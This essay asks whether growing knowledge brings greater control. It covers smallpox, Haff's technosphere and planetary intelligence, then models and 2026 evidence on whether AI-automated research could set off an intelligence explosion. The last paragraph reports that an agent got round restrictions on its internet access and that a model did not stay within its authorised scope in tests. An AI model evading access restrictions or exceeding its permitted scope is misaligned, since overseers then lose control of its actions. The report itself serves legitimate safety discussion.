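The eradication of smallpox is a good example of greater capability bringing greater control. The disease killed people for thousands of years, until people learned to vaccinate and to trace the contacts of each new case. The World Health Organization stepped up its campaign in 1967, and the last natural infection occurred in 1977. A laboratory-linked outbreak in England infected two people in 1978. There have been no known cases since, partly because the virus has no animal host to return from.

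But Deutsch's principle is about what is possible, while Hall's claim is about what happens as knowledge grows. People already know how to generate electricity without burning fossil fuels. Deutsch could reply that they still lack the political knowledge to replace those fuels fast enough. That may be true, but if every failure is blamed on missing knowledge, no failure can count against the principle. The principle also doesn't guarantee that people will find the knowledge in time to prevent the damage.

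The American geologist Peter Haff was much more pessimistic. He coined the word "technosphere" for the linked systems, such as transport, communication and government, that "metabolize fossil fuels and other energy resources". He argued that people are parts of this system and don't direct it. Billions of them would starve without its fertiliser and transport, so most have to do jobs that keep it running. For example, if the manager of a coal-fired power station closed it to protect the climate, her employers would probably replace her and restart it.

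Haff also proposed in 2014, with an argument like Ashby's, that a person can't control a technological system that can behave in more ways than the person can. This is plausible for one person facing the world economy, but governments and international bodies can respond in many more ways than any individual. The Montreal Protocol is evidence against Haff's view, since people deliberately stopped a worldwide industry from making its main products. He could reply that refrigerators kept running on other chemicals, so the ban never threatened the system. If he is right, people should be able to replace parts of the technosphere but not make it use less energy overall. A deliberate, lasting fall in world energy use would be strong evidence against him.

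### An altered planet or a regulated one

Frank and colleagues take a position between these two. They define planetary intelligence as collective knowledge that operates on a planetary scale and becomes part of how the planet works. They distinguish a planet that technology has altered by accident from one whose inhabitants deliberately adjust their effects on it to keep it stable. They put the Earth in the first group. They count the protection of the ozone layer as only a "nascent" success, because separate governments made the decisions.

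This puts Frank and colleagues in sharp disagreement with Hall, although both use the theory of autopoiesis. Hall thinks that human organisations can be autopoietic, whereas Frank and colleagues argue that today's civilisation as a whole is not, because it degrades the climate and ecosystems it needs to maintain itself.

They also describe a simple model by Savitch and colleagues (2021), which compares two times. One is how long a population takes to grow, and the other is how long its emissions take to use up the warming it can tolerate:

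γ = growth time/warming time

Suppose a population has a birth rate of 2 per cent a year, which gives a growth time of 50 years. At its full size it warms the planet by 0.03°C a year, and it can tolerate 2°C of warming. The warming time is then about 67 years, and γ, the growth time divided by the warming time, is 0.75. If new technology doubles each person's emissions, the warming time falls to 33 years and γ rises to 1.5. In the model, a population with γ above 1 overshoots the tolerable temperature and then shrinks within a few generations.

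The extra technology makes the population more capable but less secure. However, the model leaves out the possibility that people will see the danger and cut their emissions. Frank and colleagues think long-lived civilisations would need to do this, by letting knowledge of their effects on the planet change their behaviour.

Controlling some threats requires greater capability. Frank and colleagues mention early efforts to defend the Earth from asteroids, which no earlier species could have attempted. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that posed no danger, and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour. This did not require any country to give up a profitable industry. Frank and colleagues suggest that artificial intelligence, if it remained under control, might help people with the harder task of regulating their own effects on the planet.

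## Whether machine research keeps the feedback going

Hall's 2014 talk ended with Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, and with the possibility of a post-human singularity. In a 2015 talk, Hall argued that the exponential growth of knowledge was creating a singularity and might help people avoid or manage the crisis. But Moore's law has depended on a rapidly growing research effort. Once the population stops growing, that effort can't keep growing for long unless machines do more of the work.

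### Computing since 2014

Intel, the company most closely associated with Moore's law, soon fell behind its pace. In 2015 Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, said the interval between generations of chips had stretched from two years to about two and a half. The company's next generation didn't reach customers in large numbers until 2019, about five years after the one before.

Other companies stayed closer to the old pace. Nvidia's largest graphics chip had 8 billion transistors in 2015 and 80 billion in 2022, a doubling about every two years. Its 2024 successor had 208 billion, but Nvidia reached that number by joining two pieces of silicon, each about as large as chipmakers' equipment can print.

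Engineers also designed chips specifically for AI, and Google began using such chips in its data centres in 2015. These chips can work with less precise numbers, because the neural networks behind modern AI tolerate a lot of rounding. Some calculations now use four binary digits per number instead of 32. Using shorter numbers saves time and energy, but engineers can't shorten them much further, since each number needs at least one digit.

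Most of the growth in computing came from companies spending far more money on chips. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the total stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. At that pace it grows more than 100-fold in four years, while doubling every two years, as Moore's law implies, would only quadruple it.

### Buying researchers instead of raising them

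The feedback loop in Kremer's model ended when richer people started having fewer children. Growth theorists think machines could restore it, because a company with more money can buy more chips and run more copies of an AI researcher.

In Jones's equation with f at 0.5 and m at 0.75, the feedback exponent would rise from 0.5 to 1.25 if the number of researchers grew in proportion to knowledge. Growth would then accelerate, even though ideas would be just as hard to find.

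In *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue that fully automating AI research could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the mere thousands of people who work on the most advanced AI systems. Their co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic.

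The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues dispute that certainty in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), because each improvement might be harder to find than the last, or research might need something that clever machines can't quickly supply.

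Money is one such thing. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, but that outside investors pay for much of their spending. The link from knowledge to resources therefore depends partly on what investors expect, and it could weaken even while the research goes well.

### Experiments, chips and electricity

AI researchers have to test their ideas, which takes a lot of computing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments, and only 10 per cent on the final training of its models. If every idea needs its own experiment, a million extra researchers sharing the same chips would spend most of their time waiting to use them. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how easily extra researchers can make up for a shortage of experimental computing, but their results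 were inconclusive. This matters because m would be close to zero if researchers without extra chips achieved almost nothing.

Tasks that only people can do would also limit the gain. If people still have to do a tenth of the work and take as long over it as before, machines can't make the whole process more than ten times as fast.

The same arithmetic applies to software. Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each using half of the computing, and that AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total computing from 100 units to 55, and making it a million times as efficient cuts it only to about 50. Progress would speed up at first and then stall, which Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt".

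Some improvements are also worth much more in large training runs than in small ones. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which a model's capability depends on T, the computing used in training, and A, the quality of the algorithms. Capability equals T multiplied by the smaller of A and T. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it to 1,000 adds nothing more. A company with algorithms that good would have to wait for more chips to improve its models further.

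Those chips need electricity. Suppose total computing power keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, or doubling every seven months, while the energy needed per unit of computing falls by 30 per cent a year. After five years, the chips would use about 65 times as much electricity as at the start. Local opposition is already slowing data centre construction. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that it led to at least 20 American projects being cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

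### Is AI improving faster?

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI, combines the results of many tests into one score. In September 2026 Epoch reported that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. This is faster than before 2024, but the pace has been steady since then. A point has no natural meaning, so a steady rise in points could correspond to linear or exponential growth in what the models can do.

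Estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected suggest how much of the rise comes from computing and how much from better algorithms. The score rises by about 4.5 points each time training computing doubles, or each time better algorithms have the same effect. Training computing has grown four- to fivefold a year, which would add about 10 points a year. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, they add about seven more. The total of 17 is a little above the actual rise, which is reasonable for such rough figures. More than half of the progress would then come from using more computing, and a steady rise in the score would depend on that computing continuing to multiply.

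METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, uses a measure that is easier to interpret. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, puts this "time horizon" at about 6 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in 2025 and about 12 hours for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 in 2026. But METR warned in May 2026 that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. If a model can do nearly all of them, the results can't show whether its horizon is 20 hours or 200. Success half the time is also not enough for work in which one mistake can ruin a week's experiments.

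Anthropic has tried to measure how much of its research AI does. Chan and colleagues report that the company's systems completed 26 per cent of this work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so outsiders can't easily check them. The share of work AI completes also doesn't measure how much faster research becomes. If 26 per cent of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would be only about 35 per cent faster.

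The amount of code is an even weaker measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code, but acknowledged that full self-improvement was "not there yet". Engineers who can produce code with almost no effort may write a lot that they would not have bothered with before.

METR also tested AI systems on a small but real research problem, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which people compete to train a simple language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* reports that 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times as fast. People needed roughly 16 hours of work for each 1 per cent gain, mostly because they spent so much time on failed ideas. METR gave six AI models a highly optimised version from March 2026 and up to $10,000 each, and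 they made only small further improvements. This was a hard starting point because people had already found the easier gains, but a self-improving system would constantly face the same difficulty.

### A doubling at Anthropic

The strongest evidence of acceleration came later in 2026, after Anthropic gave METR extensive access to the company. *Iron Makes Iron*, a Hyperdimensional post by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, quotes METR's main finding that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) adds that about 80 per cent of the speed-up could be due to greater use of AI in research.

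This seems to conflict with Anthropic's September system card, a safety report on its model Claude Opus 5.5, in which the company found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI. But both can be right. Suppose the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase. Without the extra use of AI, the pace would have been 1.2, so AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast, a large effect but less than a doubling. Anthropic expected to reach that threshold soon. In a filing for its planned share sale, quoted by Hyperdimensional, it warned that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI.

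Critics of METR's study pointed out that Anthropic had removed much of the data from the public version. They also observed that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing even faster than its models' capabilities. If so, the acceleration might end when spending stops rising, so a faster pace doesn't necessarily mean that the feedback could sustain itself. The finding also covers only one company and tasks with clear goals, whereas Epoch's index tracks the best model from any company on a wide range of tests.

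### How strong is the loop today?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if companies stopped adding people and computing. They multiply three quantities to get the strength of the loop:

- The return to research is how fast algorithms improve compared with how fast research effort grows. Both have roughly tripled each year, so they set this at 1.
- The response of research to capability is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on Epoch's index. This is the least certain quantity.
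- The response of capability to algorithms is 6.5, the number of index points gained when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient.

Acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1, so each index point must raise research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues first estimate the actual figure from the experience of Anthropic's engineers, who reported in 2026 that AI made them four times as productive. The company's models had gained 16 index points since February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was unclear. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, which makes the product about 0.56.

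They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. But the estimate of algorithmic progress could be too low, since one of the cited studies puts it at tenfold a year. The table shows how the strength of the loop changes with both numbers, assuming research effort still triples each year.

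| Gain in research productivity over 16 points | Algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year | 3-fold | 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2 times | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4 times | 0.47 | 0.56 | 1.18 |

Only the most favourable combination exceeds 1, and even that result may be too high. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, the return to research is lower than the table assumes.

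The technologist and writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which would put its strength at about 0.1 to 0.2. The table's lower productivity gains give similar values. Naam still expects very rapid progress and concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

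An average since early 2025 can also hide a recent change. Suppose AI made researchers 1.4 times as productive after the first eight points and four times as productive after the next eight. Each of the later points would then have added about 13 per cent, close to the 15 per cent threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point has been rising. Two of them wrote in a note for METR (2026) that their calibration was "very loose" and that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

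### If machines did all the research

Chan and colleagues consider full automation, in which AI does all the research. Doubling the software's efficiency would then double the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. The last two quantities in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation would multiply to at least 1, and the outcome would depend mainly on the return to research, r. The journalist 董 reports in *AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文* that Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between about 1.2 and 1.9, based on the history of three areas of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed in that range, progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

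The result is very sensitive to r. In a simple model where twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas, the feedback exponent is 2 − 1/r. The table gives the time until progress is ten times as fast, assuming algorithms start by improving threefold a year.

| Return to research r | Feedback exponent | Time until progress is ten times as fast | Improvement in algorithms by then |
|---|---|---|---|
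| 0.8 | 0.75 | never | – |
| 1 | 1 | never | – |
| 1.2 | 1.17 | 4.9 years | 1 million-fold |
| 1.9 | 1.47 | 1.7 years | about 130-fold |

A sudden jump in the number of researchers could make the early stages faster than this. But with r at 1.2, algorithms would have to improve a million-fold without reaching a limit, which is much harder to believe than a 130-fold improvement. The historical estimates also come from a period when researchers had more computing power every year. If some of the progress attributed to research came from larger experiments, r would be lower when the number of chips is fixed.

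Chan and colleagues think preliminary evidence suggests that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate. But they acknowledge that limited hardware, incomplete automation or diminishing returns could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), which cites Axios.

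### Faster software and the rest of knowledge

Hall's claim is about knowledge in general, but AI research could accelerate without much effect on other fields. Cunningham and colleagues expect machines to progress fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and much of mathematics. A new drug still has to go through years of trials, and a new crop still has to grow. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten reported that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4 per cent over the next three years.

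Faster research also doesn't guarantee the kind of knowledge Hall hoped would help manage a singularity, because AI can become more capable without people gaining enough control over it. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI paused training of advanced models twice in 2026, the second time after an agent got round restrictions on its internet access. Reuters then reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.
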